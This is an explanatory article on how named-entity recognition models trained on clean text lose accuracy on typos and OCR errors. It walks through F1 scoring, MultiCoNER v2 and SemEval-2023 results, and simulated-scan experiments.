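# Named-entity recognition on misspelled and OCR-damaged text: how far models trained on clean text fall, and what noisy test sets show

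## Named-entity recognition, its scores, and how character errors reach the labels

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person, place or organisation. The Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions in extracting information from text, introduced the task in 1995. It is now used in search engines, translation, question answering and the indexing of archives. People often search archives for names. *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Hamdi and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which 80% of search queries on Gallica, the French national library's digital collection, contained a proper name.

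Most NER models learn from clean, edited sentences, which look quite different from scanned newspapers and chat messages. The usual English source is CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters news stories from 1996 described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003). It has 14,987 training sentences and 3,684 test sentences, labelled by hand for persons, locations, organisations and "miscellaneous", which includes words like "Italian" and events like "1000 Lakes Rally". On the test set, the best system of 2003 scored 88.8 out of 100, and BERT, the language model that Google released in 2018, scored 92.8.

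### Tags and clues

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder give the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad." A system receives the sentence as a sequence of tokens (words and punctuation marks) and must tag each one.

| Token | U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | B-ORG | O | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O |

B marks the first token of a mention, which is one occurrence of a name in the text. I marks each later token of the mention, and O marks tokens outside any mention. A two-word name such as "Alfonse D'Amato" gets B-PER and then I-PER. Researchers call this tagging sequence labelling. Some add tags for the last token of a name and for single-token names. The system outputs only tags, and software then assembles the mentions from them, so one wrong tag inside a long name changes the name.

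A model has to learn to combine several clues to recognise a named entity, because no single clue is reliable. The word itself helps only if it was in the training data, and few English texts contain a surname like "Ekeus". Its shape helps more, because it starts with a capital in the middle of a sentence. Endings can also indicate the type, as "-sson" does for Swedish people and "-vitch" for Russians. The surrounding words help too, since "official" often comes before a person and "heads for" makes a place likely. Ehrmann and colleagues give "Senator" as an example of such a trigger word, and "Committee" as a word that often ends an organisation's name.

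In 2003 developers still chose features by hand, and fifteen of the sixteen systems in that year's CoNLL competition used the word itself as one. Neural networks now learn their own features, but their input still consists of characters.

### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring uses three counts: the mentions in the text, the mentions the system marked, and the marked mentions that are correct. Precision (P) is the number of correct mentions divided by the number marked, and recall (R) is the number correct divided by the number in the text. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which equals twice the number correct divided by the sum of the number marked and the number in the text. Under the CoNLL rule, a marked mention is correct only if it has the same first token, last token and type as the true mention.

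Suppose a small test set holds ten mentions, eight persons and two places, and a system does this:

| | Contained | Marked | Right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 8 | 8 | 7 | 87.5 |
| Places | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50.0 |
| All pooled | 10 | 10 | 8 | 80.0 |

Micro-F1 pools all mentions and comes to 80. Macro-F1 averages the scores of the two types, (87.5 + 50) / 2 = 68.75, and is lower because the two places count as much as the eight persons. Gaps of this size also occur on real test sets. On the Swedish part of *MultiCoNER v2* (Fetahu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a collection with 33 types of name, the same model scored 70 in micro-F1 and 57 in macro-F1. A loss in one measure is therefore not comparable with a loss in the other.

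Suppose the person the system got wrong appears in the text "Unless Karl Smith resigns", and the system marked "Unless Karl Smith". The example comes from Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, a blog post on the oddities of F1. The system gets no credit for the partial match. The mention it marked is false, which lowers precision, and the true mention is missing, which lowers recall. If the system had marked nothing in that sentence, the counts would be ten mentions contained, nine marked and eight right. F1 would be 16/19, or 84.2, which is four points higher than when the system adds one word to the name.

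Manning sorted the errors of his own system on the CoNLL-2003 development data and found 118 missed names, 120 false detections, and 649 names with a wrong type, a wrong boundary or both. Errors in the last group, which F1 penalises twice, made up nearly three quarters of the total.

The usual measure of harm is the drop in F1, which is F1 on clean text minus F1 on the same text with errors. Suppose a system labels all ten names in a clean text correctly. If a typo makes it miss one, F1 falls from 100 to 94.7, but if the typo makes it label a place as a person, F1 falls to 90. A ten-point drop therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed share of lost names, because its size depends on whether the errors make the model miss names or mislabel them.

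### Counting the errors in the text

From here on, "noise" means wrong characters in a text whose labels are correct. Label noise, which Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) study in *NOISEBENCH*, means wrong annotations on a text that may be clean, such as "Swiss" tagged as a location.

Two rates measure noise in the text. The character error rate (CER) counts the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to get from one version to the other, and divides by the length of the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the percentage of words with at least one wrong character. Here is the example sentence with three substitutions:

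"U.N. officia1 Ekcus heads for Raghdad"

The correct version has 37 characters, counting spaces, and six words. Three characters are wrong, so the CER is 3/37, or 8.1%. Three words are wrong, including two of the three names, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%. If the same three errors were all in one word, as in "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Raqhdcd", the CER would still be 8.1%, but the WER would be only 16.7%.

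If each character goes wrong independently with probability c, a word of n characters has a (1 − c)^n chance of containing no errors. At a CER of 8.9%, that chance is 63% for a five-letter word, which puts the WER near 37%. In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) simulated errors of optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of print into text, on the English CoNLL-2003 data and got a CER of 8.9% and a WER of 35.6%. Longer names are more likely to contain an error. "Alfonse D'Amato" has fourteen characters without the space, so at the same CER it would be correct only 27% of the time.

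The way character errors are spread across words can matter more than their number. Namysl and colleagues also corrupted the German CoNLL-2003 data with two published lists of misspellings. Both versions had a CER of about 8%, but the WER was 26.5% in one and 45.5% in the other, so neither rate alone fully describes the damage.

### Broken subwords

Most transformer models, including BERT, process text as subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. When a word is missing from the vocabulary, BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show how this splits misspelled words. "Nature" is in the vocabulary and stays whole, but "natuee" becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e", where the two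 hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. "Rathee", a misspelling of "rather", becomes "rat" and "##hee", so the model receives the token for an unrelated word.

The same thing happens in newer tokenizers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how large language models put words back together, gives the example of "development", which is a single token when spelled correctly. The tokenizer splits it into three pieces ("de", "vel", "oment") when the "p" is missing, and into four when two letters are swapped.

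Kumar and colleagues replaced 5% of the characters in a sentence-similarity test with neighbouring keys, and BERT's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They blame the tokenizer. Their examples fit that explanation, but their experiment is weaker evidence. They replaced BERT's tokenizer with one that keeps words whole and with one that cuts them into runs of up to six characters, and the scores got worse. But they did not retrain BERT, whose vocabulary lacks most of those units, so the scores would have got worse whatever had caused the original fall. A test by Benamar and colleagues (2022) on two French versions of BERT, described in the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), supports the explanation more directly. They paired 100 misspelt words from each of three kinds of text with the correct forms and compared the vectors of the tokens. The average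 similarity was 39% in medical text, 27% in emails and 19% in legal text.

None of the mistyped words in these examples is a name, but many names are split into pieces even when spelled correctly. In Kumar and colleagues' sentence about the actor Ben Bratt, the correctly spelled surname becomes "brat", "##t". *Can BERT Dig It?* (2021), a study of Dutch archaeological reports, shows the place name "Swifterbant" split into "Swift", "##er", "##bant". *What's in a Name?* (2020) gives "Tobey" as "To", "##bey" and "Injuin" as "In", "##juin". It also mentions a case in which a grammar-correction model deleted the name, probably because a preposition "In" was not needed there. The paper describes this evidence as anecdotal.

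A typo in a rare name replaces one unusual series of word pieces with another, so the model may lose little accuracy. Accuracy should drop more on familiar names, which the model normally receives whole. This is a prediction from how the text is split, not a measured result. Models that read single characters avoid the splitting, but typos may still lower their accuracy.

Most of this evidence dates from the BERT era. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that OCR errors only slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on historical documents.

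### Lost capitals and damaged context

Namysl and colleagues list a few sentences on which a model trained on clean text makes errors. They chose these sentences to demonstrate their own training method, which handles them correctly, so the list shows how models fail but not how often.

One example is a line of football results in which "Raul Gonzalez" and "Juan Pizzi" were typed as "raul gonzalez" and "juan Pizzi". The model marked only "gonzalez" and "Pizzi", so it scored zero for both names under the boundary rule above. OCR can also misread a capital as a different, lowercase letter. When the J in the team name "Hapoel Jerusalem" became an l, the model marked only "Hapoel" as the organisation. Because capitals are a strong clue to names in English, the position of an error within a name should matter as well as the number of errors. Experiments with simulated scans have measured how much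 a damaged first letter affects recognition.

Other errors in the list change the entity type. "SPAN1SH", with the digit 1 for the letter I, was labelled a person. "Po'land", in a sentence that begins "EU, Poland agree", was labelled an organisation.

The effect of damage to the context is harder to isolate. One of the misspelling lists turned "Plastic surgery gets boost in Brazil" into "Plastic surgury hets boost is Brazland", and the model labelled "Brazland" as a person. Both the name and "in", the only other word that signals a place, had changed, so we can't tell from this example which change caused the mistake. There is some indirect evidence that context matters by itself. Namysl and colleagues found that training on noisy sentences reduced mistakes even on the tokens in the noisy test that contained no errors. They suggest that the neighbours of those tokens were damaged.

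### Split and joined words

A lost or added space causes a different problem, because tags attach to tokens. If OCR splits a word in two, someone has to decide which part carries the tag. If it joins a name to the word before it, only part of the resulting token belongs to the name.

Ehrmann and colleagues reproduce an article from the Swiss newspaper *L'Impartial* of 31 December 1918, as the Swiss National Library's OCR rendered it. One passage refers to a member of parliament as "le'Conseiller national-Horace Mîcbelr. ani >". The man is presumably Horace Micheli. An apostrophe joins the article "le" to his title, and a hyphen joins the title to his first name. The surname has wrong letters and runs into a full stop, which would normally end a sentence. A human reader still sees at once that this is a person.

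Page layout also breaks up words and sentences. Newspaper columns are narrow, so many words are hyphenated at the end of a line. If the software misjudges the columns, it can read a line straight across several of them, which makes the sentence nonsense even though the characters are correct.

Repair is also difficult because spacing and spelling errors interact. *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors* (2020) found that methods trained on text without typos tend to split misspelled words, so that "unwnted" becomes "unw nted". They also merge pieces that happen to form a correct word, so that "as well", mistyped as "s well", becomes "swell".

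### Typing errors and OCR errors

Typists often hit a neighbouring key, so that a d becomes an e, s, x, c, f or r. They also skip, repeat or swap letters. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language models on altered text, has separate routines for these slips ("word" to "worf", "Ireland" to "Irland") and another that alters only names ("Shanghai" to "Shenghai"). A mistyped word usually stays recognisable and keeps roughly its length. When typists get a space wrong, they mostly leave it out.

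OCR errors depend on the shapes of the letters and the condition of the page. OCR may read I as 1 or a comma as a full stop. It inserts spaces inside words more often than it drops them between words. Ink showing through from the other side, stains, faint print and skewed scans add errors in patches. In the *L'Impartial* article, "la Belgique" is correct, but a few lines earlier a word has become "pu. s >s « _jnces". Ehrmann and colleagues add that libraries scanned their holdings at different times with different software, so the errors vary between collections.

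Test sets do not always separate typing errors from OCR errors. The noise in MultiCoNER v2 is meant to imitate users' typing, but a fifth of its errors replace a letter with one that looks similar.

Using artificial noise also means assuming that the original labels still apply. Researchers copy the tags from the clean sentence onto the corrupted one, which makes sense only while a reader could still tell what the name was. Namysl and colleagues put the limit at a CER of about 20%. They corrupt each character independently, which spreads the errors over many words, most of which stay readable. A real stain concentrates the errors, so at the same CER it damages fewer names but makes some of them unreadable.

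## Typing errors in a multilingual test set: MultiCoNER 2

MultiCoNER v2, the dataset behind the Swedish scores above, also tests how well models cope with typing errors. Fetahu and colleagues at Amazon left its training sentences clean and added errors to part of the test set. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (Fetahu, Kar and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition that used the same data and drew 47 teams. The competition was called MultiCoNER 2, and people often use that name for the dataset too.

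### Short sentences from Wikipedia

The dataset covers twelve languages: Bangla, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian. It has 33 types of name in six groups: persons, locations, groups, products, creative works and medical terms. (Amazon's release page, *MultiCoNER Datasets*, gives 36, but the paper lists 33.) The types are narrow. A person can be an artist, athlete, cleric, politician, scientist, sports manager or "other", so a model that finds a scientist's name but labels it as a politician gets no credit.

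Fetahu and colleagues used software to label the sentences from Wikipedia's links. Many names in Wikipedia link to other articles, and each of those articles has an entry in Wikidata, a database that records what kind of thing the article is about. The only manual step was matching Wikidata categories to their entity types. They kept only sentences of 28 to 128 characters, so that the model would get little help from the context. They also removed sentences with a capitalised name that had no link, because a model that correctly found such a name would be marked wrong. For Chinese and three other languages, they machine-translated English sentences.

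The English data has 16,778 training sentences and 249,980 test sentences, and few of the test names occur in the training data. All the text is in lower case and mostly without punctuation, so lost capitals do not contribute to any drop in scores that typing errors cause.

### How the errors get in

Fetahu and colleagues added errors in seven of the languages: Chinese, English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. They corrupted 30% of the test sentences in each language. To choose how many words to damage in each of these sentences, they drew a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, cut off at 3, and added one.

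A Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 1 : 1 : 1/2 : 1/6. With values above 3 excluded and one added to each remaining value, 3/8 of the corrupted sentences should have one damaged word, 3/8 two, 3/16 three and 1/16 four, for an average of 1.94.

Each damaged word comes from a name with a probability of 80% and from the context otherwise. It then gets one slip, which the software picks from six. Here they are with their probabilities, applied to the word "league":

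| Slip | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a letter from a neighbouring key | 10% | leaghue |
| Replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key | 20% | leafue |
| Replace a letter with one that looks similar | 20% | 1eague |
| Skip a letter | 20% | legue |
| Swap two consecutive letters | 10% | leauge |
| Repeat a letter | 20% | leaague |

One of the English sentences that Fetahu and colleagues print as examples is "he also provided the voice of general wade eiling in justice league unlimited". It contains a person of the type "other" (Wade Eiling, a comics character) and a visual work (*Justice League Unlimited*, a television series). Suppose this sentence is among the 30% and the Poisson draw is 1, so that two words need damaging. The chance that both come from names is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Suppose the software picks "eiling" and "league", replaces the l in the first with the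 digit 1, and swaps the g and the u in the second. The model then reads:

"he also provided the voice of general wade ei1ing in justice leauge unlimited"

The tags stay the same. Only two of the thirteen words are wrong, a WER of 15%, but both names now contain an error. The CER is 3.9% if the swap counts as two substitutions.

Sentences in the dataset average about 14 words, so the word error rate is around 14% in the corrupted sentences and 4% over a whole test set, far below the 35.6% of Namysl and colleagues' simulated OCR. But an English test sentence has about 1.5 names, and a corrupted one has about 1.55 damaged name words (80% of 1.94), or roughly one per name. None of the six kinds of typing error affects a space, so words never split or merge and each token keeps its tag.

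For Chinese, the software instead replaces whole characters with others that look or sound alike, for example 防 with 访 (similar shape) or 房 (similar sound), and 85% of the errors are in names. A Chinese name is often only two or three characters long, so one wrong character changes a large part of it, unlike one wrong letter in an English word.

Fetahu and colleagues give the cut-off as 3 when they describe the test set and as 4 when they describe a later experiment. They may mean the same limit, counted before and after adding one. If they did use two different cut-offs, the average number of damaged words would be 1.94 with a cut-off of 3 and 1.98 with a cut-off of 4, a difference too small to matter.

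### What the errors cost the baseline

The baseline model is XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer that Facebook trained on text in 100 languages. After further training on the clean sentences, it had a macro-F1 about 10 points lower on the corrupted part of the test set than on the clean part.

That figure is an average over seven languages. Fetahu and colleagues also list the baseline's F1 for each type on both parts. Averaging the 33 types gives the macro-F1 for each language:

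| Language | Clean part | Noisy part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 60.1 | 52.4 | 7.7 |
| English | 55.4 | 47.5 | 7.9 |
| Spanish | 56.1 | 47.2 | 8.9 |
| French | 58.7 | 49.5 | 9.2 |
| Portuguese | 56.2 | 46.9 | 9.3 |
| Swedish | 60.3 | 50.1 | 10.2 |
| Chinese | 60.9 | 43.5 | 17.5 |

Without Chinese, the average loss is 8.9 points, which is moderate for about one typing error per name. In English the model keeps about 86% of its score.

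Each test sentence is either clean or corrupted, so the two columns come from different sentences. If the sentences to corrupt were chosen at random, chance differences between the two parts should mostly cancel out in English, which has about 75,000 corrupted sentences. They cancel less well for rare entity types, which count as much as common ones in macro-F1. The baseline's F1 on private companies was higher on the noisy part in Spanish (36 against 31) and in Swedish (19 against 11), and typos are unlikely to have helped the model recognise companies. In Portuguese, the F1 on private companies was zero on both parts, so it could not fall. A better design would score the same sentences before and after corruption.

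### Why the curve is nearly a straight line

Fetahu and colleagues also varied the percentage of corrupted sentences, up to 50%. At 50%, macro-F1 had fallen by about 9 points in Chinese and by 4 to 5.5 points in the other languages. They report a Spearman correlation of −0.998 between noise level and performance.

The horizontal axis shows the corruption share, which is the percentage of sentences with errors. The severity, or number of errors in a corrupted sentence, stays the same along the whole curve. Going from 10% to 50% means that more sentences are corrupted, but each is no more damaged than before. The curve therefore doesn't show how models respond to more errors per sentence.

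Let C be the score on clean sentences, N the score on corrupted ones, and p the share of corrupted sentences. If scores averaged like ordinary numbers, the score on the whole test set would be

(1 − p) × C + p × N = C − p × (C − N).

If corrupted sentences score 10 points lower than clean ones, corrupting 30% of the sentences lowers the total by 3 points, and corrupting 50% lowers it by 5. The total therefore falls in a straight line as the share grows, with a slope equal to the difference between clean and noisy scores in the table above. At a share of 50%, the fall should be half that difference, which is 3.9 to 5.1 points for the six European languages and 8.7 points for Chinese. These figures match the falls read off the paper's curve almost exactly.

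The correlation doesn't measure the size of the drop either. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings, so it only measures whether the score goes down each time the share goes up. Any model that does worse on corrupted sentences will get a value close to −1, whether it loses one point on them or forty.

The F1 score on the pooled sentences is a weighted average of the scores on the clean and corrupted ones. F1's denominator is the number of mentions the model marks plus the number in the text, so each group is weighted by that sum rather than by its number of sentences. Suppose the clean sentences contain 700 mentions and the corrupted ones 300, and the model marks 700 in the first group but only 240 in the second because typos make it overlook some. The weights are then 1,400 and 540, so the corrupted part counts for 27.8% of the score instead of 30%. If F1 is 10 points lower on the corrupted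 part, the total is 2.8 points below the clean score.

In practice the error is tiny. The formula can be checked against the baseline's macro-F1 on the full test sets, which appears in the competition report:

| Language | Predicted from the two parts | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| English | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Spanish | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Portuguese | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| French | 56.0 | 55.9 |
| Swedish | 57.2 | 57.2 |
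| Italian | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Chinese | 55.7 | 58.0 |

Only Chinese is off by more than a tenth of a point. The likely reason is a fault in the Chinese breakdown, where artworks and aerospace manufacturers score zero on clean sentences, though they score 46 and 56 on the whole test set. Those numbers can't all be right, because a pooled F1 always lies between the F1 scores of its parts.

So we can't tell from the curve what happens when users type worse. Measuring that would require keeping the sentences fixed and raising the number of typing errors per sentence or word.

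### Errors in names and errors around them

The more informative experiment changes where the errors fall. Fetahu and colleagues corrupted every test sentence twice, once with errors only in the context and once with errors only in the names. They drew the number of errors in the same way both times. They included Ukrainian here, although its official test set has no noisy part. These are the baseline's macro-F1 scores:

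| Language | Errors in the context | Errors in the names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| English | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Chinese | 55 | 48 | 7 |
| Italian | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| Spanish | 51 | 42 | 9 |
| Portuguese | 51 | 42 | 9 |
| Swedish | 55 | 44 | 11 |
| Ukrainian | 54 | 41 | 13 |

In all eight languages, errors in names lower scores more than errors in other words do, by about 9 points on average. This comparison uses the same sentences for both kinds of error, so it is better evidence than the comparison between the clean and noisy parts of the test set.

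The number of errors is the same in both cases, but a sentence has about 14 words and only one or two names. Two typos in the names will often damage every name in the sentence, while two in the context leave most of it intact. The experiment therefore shows that one typo in a name lowers the score more than one typo elsewhere, but not that names matter more to the model than context when the same fraction of each is damaged. Context does matter, since English falls from 55 on the clean part to 48 when only the words around the names have errors.

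The scores also don't quite match those on the official noisy part. In English, where 80% of the errors in that part fall on names, the expected score is about 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 48, or 43, but the baseline got 47.5. In Chinese it scored lower than expected, at 43.5 instead of about 49. The two cut-offs of the Poisson draw are too close to explain these differences. The ranking of name errors against context errors is consistent across languages, but the exact sizes of the losses are less certain.

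### Which types lose most

Among the types of name, drinks lose most on average, at 17 points, followed by "other" locations (17), organisations (13), symptoms (13) and stations (12 to 13). These averages leave out Chinese, whose losses are much larger and whose breakdown has the fault mentioned above. In Swedish, "other" locations fall from 96 to 65, the largest loss for any type in any language except Chinese.

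The baseline's scores drop least on persons. They fall by 3 points on scientists and sports managers, by 4 on athletes, and by 6 on clerics, the largest drop among the seven person types. In English, the baseline scores 37 on scientists both with and without typos. The competition report also found that systems were most robust on persons. It found groups the most vulnerable, whereas the baseline loses somewhat more on locations than on groups.

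There are two plausible reasons for the small loss on persons. Most people in Wikipedia have a first name and a surname, so a typo in one leaves the other intact. Also, low scores on types like scientists come largely from confusing them with other kinds of people. XLM-RoBERTa already makes that mistake on clean text, so typos have fewer correct predictions to spoil. Drinks, by contrast, are often a single short word, and many are ordinary nouns that are hard to recognise as names even when spelled correctly. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

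### How the competition systems did

The teams in SemEval-2023 Task 2 trained on the clean sentences, and the organisers ranked them by macro-F1 on the full test sets, clean and noisy sentences together. Most of the best systems searched Wikipedia or Wikidata for the names in a sentence and gave the model what they found.

Across all teams and languages, Fetahu and colleagues found an average loss of 10 points on the noisy part of the test set, the same as for the baseline. The loss was 11.1 points when the errors were in names and 4.3 points when they were in the context.

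This split is less clean than the baseline experiment. A corrupted sentence can have errors in both names and context, and the scores suggest that the organisers counted such sentences under names. By the recipe, about 9% of the corrupted sentences should have errors in the context only. This fits the results of the winning English system, which scored 79.1 on sentences with errors in names, 86.3 on sentences with errors in the context and 79.8 on both together. Those scores imply that the context sentences make up 9.5% of the weight. But a sentence with only one error is far more likely to have undamaged names, so under the recipe the context-only sentences have 1.2 errors on average and the rest have 2.0. The number of errors therefore explains part of the difference between 11.1 and 4.3.

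The averages also cover systems that behaved very differently. Here are seven from the English track, with their scores and the points they lost:

| System | Clean | Noisy | Loss | Loss, errors in names | Loss, errors in context only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMO-NLP | 88.1 | 79.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| PAI | 86.2 | 65.4 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 1.4 |
| Samsung Research China | 85.4 | 77.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
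| CAIR-NLP | 81.3 | 74.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| FII_Better | 65.7 | 52.7 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| CLaC | 57.7 | 49.1 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| LLM-RM | 54.7 | 46.3 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The PAI team built a table of names and their properties from Wikidata and looked up the names in each sentence by matching strings. Its system had the second-best score on clean text, but the method fails when a name has a typo, because "somy xpria" does not match the entry for "sony xperia". Typos in the surrounding words hardly hurt it, since the intact name still matches.

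CLaC and LLM-RM fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa without using outside knowledge, and their scores fell almost as much from errors in the context as from errors in names. That makes sense if a model without outside knowledge has to work out the type of an unfamiliar name from the words around it. But FII_Better, which fine-tuned BERT and also used no outside knowledge, lost much more from errors in names.

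DAMO-NLP and CAIR-NLP also relied on outside text but lost far less than PAI. DAMO-NLP retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and Wikidata entries, and CAIR-NLP used search engines. Search engines usually return relevant results for misspelled queries, which may be why CAIR-NLP lost less, but the competition report includes no test of this.

Only 30% of the sentences had errors, so PAI's loss of 20.8 points on those sentences lowered its total score only from 86.2 to 80.0. It finished third of 34 teams in English, but would have finished ninth on the noisy sentences alone.

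The effect was more extreme in Chinese. The team SRCB, which also searched Wikidata and Wikipedia for the names it detected, fell from 87.2 to 39.4. That 48-point loss was the largest in the competition. SRCB ranked seventeenth on the noisy sentences but still finished third of 22 overall. When the errors were only in the context, it scored 88.4, slightly above its score on clean text. NetEase.AI, which won the Chinese track by 8 points, used a BERT model to correct the spelling of each sentence before looking for names. It still lost 19 points on the noisy part, but its 69.1 there was the best score of any team.

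### Newer models

The competition closed in January 2023, and no team submitted labels from ChatGPT. DAMO-NLP tested ChatGPT on the multilingual test set and got a macro-F1 of 14.8, against 84.5 for its own system. That score is for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and combines clean and noisy sentences, so it is weak evidence of how typos affected even that version.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a more recent comparison on different data, tested three ways of finding personal information in difficult text, including text with typos. Qwen, a large language model from Alibaba, reached an F1 of 86.9 on the typos. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that relies heavily on fixed patterns, reached 65.9, and spaCy, a language-processing library with a trained neural model, reached 52.2. Typos were the hardest category for Presidio and spaCy, but Qwen did worse on text that mixes languages, where it scored 81.7.

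These scores are for text with typos, and there are no scores for a clean version of the same text, so they don't give a drop to compare with XLM-RoBERTa's 8 points in English. Personal data can also include items that are not names, such as phone numbers. *Mind the Gap* attributes Qwen's result to misspellings in the internet text it was trained on. This is plausible, but no experiment in the comparison separates that effect from other differences between the models, such as their size.

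## Simulated scans: OCR errors added to news text

The typing errors in MultiCoNER 2 never affect a space, so every word keeps its tag. OCR also splits and joins words, and few labelled datasets have both clean and OCR versions. Researchers have therefore simulated scans. They turn labelled news text into page images, damage the images, run OCR on them and copy the labels onto the output.

### A straight line from 2000

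In *Named Entity Extraction from Noisy Input* (2000), Miller, Boisen and colleagues printed about 45 *Wall Street Journal* articles and scanned the pages. Their tagger, IdentiFinder, was a statistical model of word sequences inside and outside names. It was trained on clean *Journal* text and marked dates, times, percentages and sums of money as well as names.

| Input | WER | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
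| Original text | 0 | 95.3 | |
| Laser-printed pages | 2.7 | 92.5 | 2.8 |
| Degraded images | 13.7 | 86.6 | 8.7 |
| Degraded images, weaker OCR | 19.1 | 82.5 | 12.8 |

Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the three OCR results and concluded that the loss is linear, at 0.6 points of F1 for each point of WER. They also ran the tagger on the output of speech recognisers, and estimated a loss of about 8 points at a WER of 15% for both kinds of input.

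That figure fits speech, where F1 fell from 90.5 to 82.2, but it is a little low for OCR. The tagger had already lost 8.7 points at a WER of 13.7%, and the fitted line gives a loss of about 10 points at 15% WER, measured from the score on the original text. That score lies about a point above the line, so the first errors lower F1 more than later ones.

More clean training data did not narrow the gap. With an eighth of the data, the tagger scored 92.4 on the original text and 79.6 on the worst OCR text. With all of it, both scores were 2.9 points higher and the gap was still 12.8 points.

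### Damaged pages in three languages

Twenty years later, Hamdi, Jean-Caurant and colleagues, in *Assessing and Minimizing the Impact of OCR Quality on Named Entity Recognition* (2020), ran a much larger experiment of this kind. They used the English test set of CoNLL-2003 and the Dutch and Spanish ones from the previous year's competition. After converting the text to images, they used a program called DocCreator to add four kinds of damage:

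- small ink spots on the letters, as on old paper or from a badly set scanner
- "phantom" ink around worn letters
- ink showing through from the back of the page
- blur

Each of the four kinds of damage came in a light and a heavy version. Another version combined all four at the light level, and one had no damage. Tesseract, a free OCR program, read the images. RETAS, a tool for aligning two versions of a text, then matched Tesseract's output to the original so that the labels could be carried over.

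*An Analysis of the Performance of Named Entity Recognition over OCRed Documents* (2019), a pilot study by Hamdi, Jean-Caurant and colleagues, gives an example in which OCR read a blurred image of "Pierre Van Hoydonk scored for Glasgow Rangers" as "Pierre |n Hoyoom scores on Glasgow Rimfen". The named-entity model marked only "Pierre" as a person and "Glasgow" as a place.

In 2020 Hamdi and colleagues compared four systems trained on clean text. One was Stanford's CoreNLP, an older tool. The other three were LSTMs, recurrent neural networks that read the sentence in both directions and use both whole words and their characters. These scores are for the LSTM that did best on clean English:

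| Page images | CER | WER | F1 | Loss | Loss per point of WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | | | 90.90 | | |
| No damage | 1.7 | 8.5 | 87.45 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| Show-through, light | 1.8 | 8.5 | 86.11 | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| Show-through, heavy | 1.8 | 8.6 | 83.96 | 6.9 | 0.81 |
| Phantom ink, light | 1.7 | 8.8 | 87.01 | 3.9 | 0.44 |
| Phantom ink, heavy | 1.8 | 10.0 | 85.20 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| Blur, light | 6.3 | 20.0 | 71.03 | 19.9 | 0.99 |
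| Ink spots, light | 3.6 | 21.8 | 74.11 | 16.8 | 0.77 |
| All four, light | 6.9 | 22.8 | 70.82 | 20.1 | 0.88 |
| Ink spots, heavy | 4.3 | 23.7 | 68.77 | 22.1 | 0.93 |
| Blur, heavy | 41.3 | 54.0 | 60.31 | 30.6 | 0.57 |

Even sharp images cost 3.5 points, because Tesseract got 8.5% of the words wrong without any help from DocCreator.

### Testing the straight line

If the loss were proportional to the WER, the last column would be constant, but it runs from 0.41 to 0.99. A least-squares line through the ten OCR results gives a loss of 0.62 points for each point of WER. This is close to Miller's 0.6 but only weak support for it, because heavy blur is so far from the other results that it largely determines the slope. Without heavy blur, the loss is 1.1 points for each point of WER.

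The loss is small up to a WER of 10% and large from 20%. F1 falls by 1.4 points per point of WER between sharp images and light blur, but by only 0.3 between heavy ink spots and heavy blur. No version has a WER between 10% and 20%, so the data don't show where the steep drop begins.

The flat part occurs because further errors in an already unrecognizable word do not lower the score. If a word and its space take up about six characters, a word hit by ink spots has about one wrong character, while a word hit by heavy blur has four or five and is usually unrecognizable. Heavy blur still leaves 46% of the words intact. If the system kept its clean-text precision and found only intact names, its F1 would be about 57, assuming that blur damages names as often as other words. Its actual F1 was 60.

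Gupte, Romanov and colleagues (2021), in *Lights, Camera, Action! A Framework to Improve NLP Accuracy over OCR documents*, made a second set of simulated scans at Microsoft with their own tool, Genalog, and a commercial OCR service. On CoNLL-2003, their tagger's F1 fell from 86.0 to 82.0 at a WER of 5.4%. On CoNLL-2012, another English collection, it fell from 83.2 to 78.3 at a WER of 7.5% and to 51.7 at 33.4%. These losses are 0.74, 0.65 and 0.94 points of F1 per point of WER, all within the range of the table above.

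Labels such as "heavy blur" are of little use for comparing damage across tools. Heavy blur was by far the most harmful damage in Hamdi and colleagues' test, but in Genalog it lowered the score by about 5 points, while heavy show-through lowered it by 27. Gupte and colleagues also measured a word error rate (WER) of 7.3% on a large collection of real scans, close to the rate for their light simulated damage. Tesseract's WER on undamaged images in 2020 was slightly higher than this 2021 result, which came from a commercial service.

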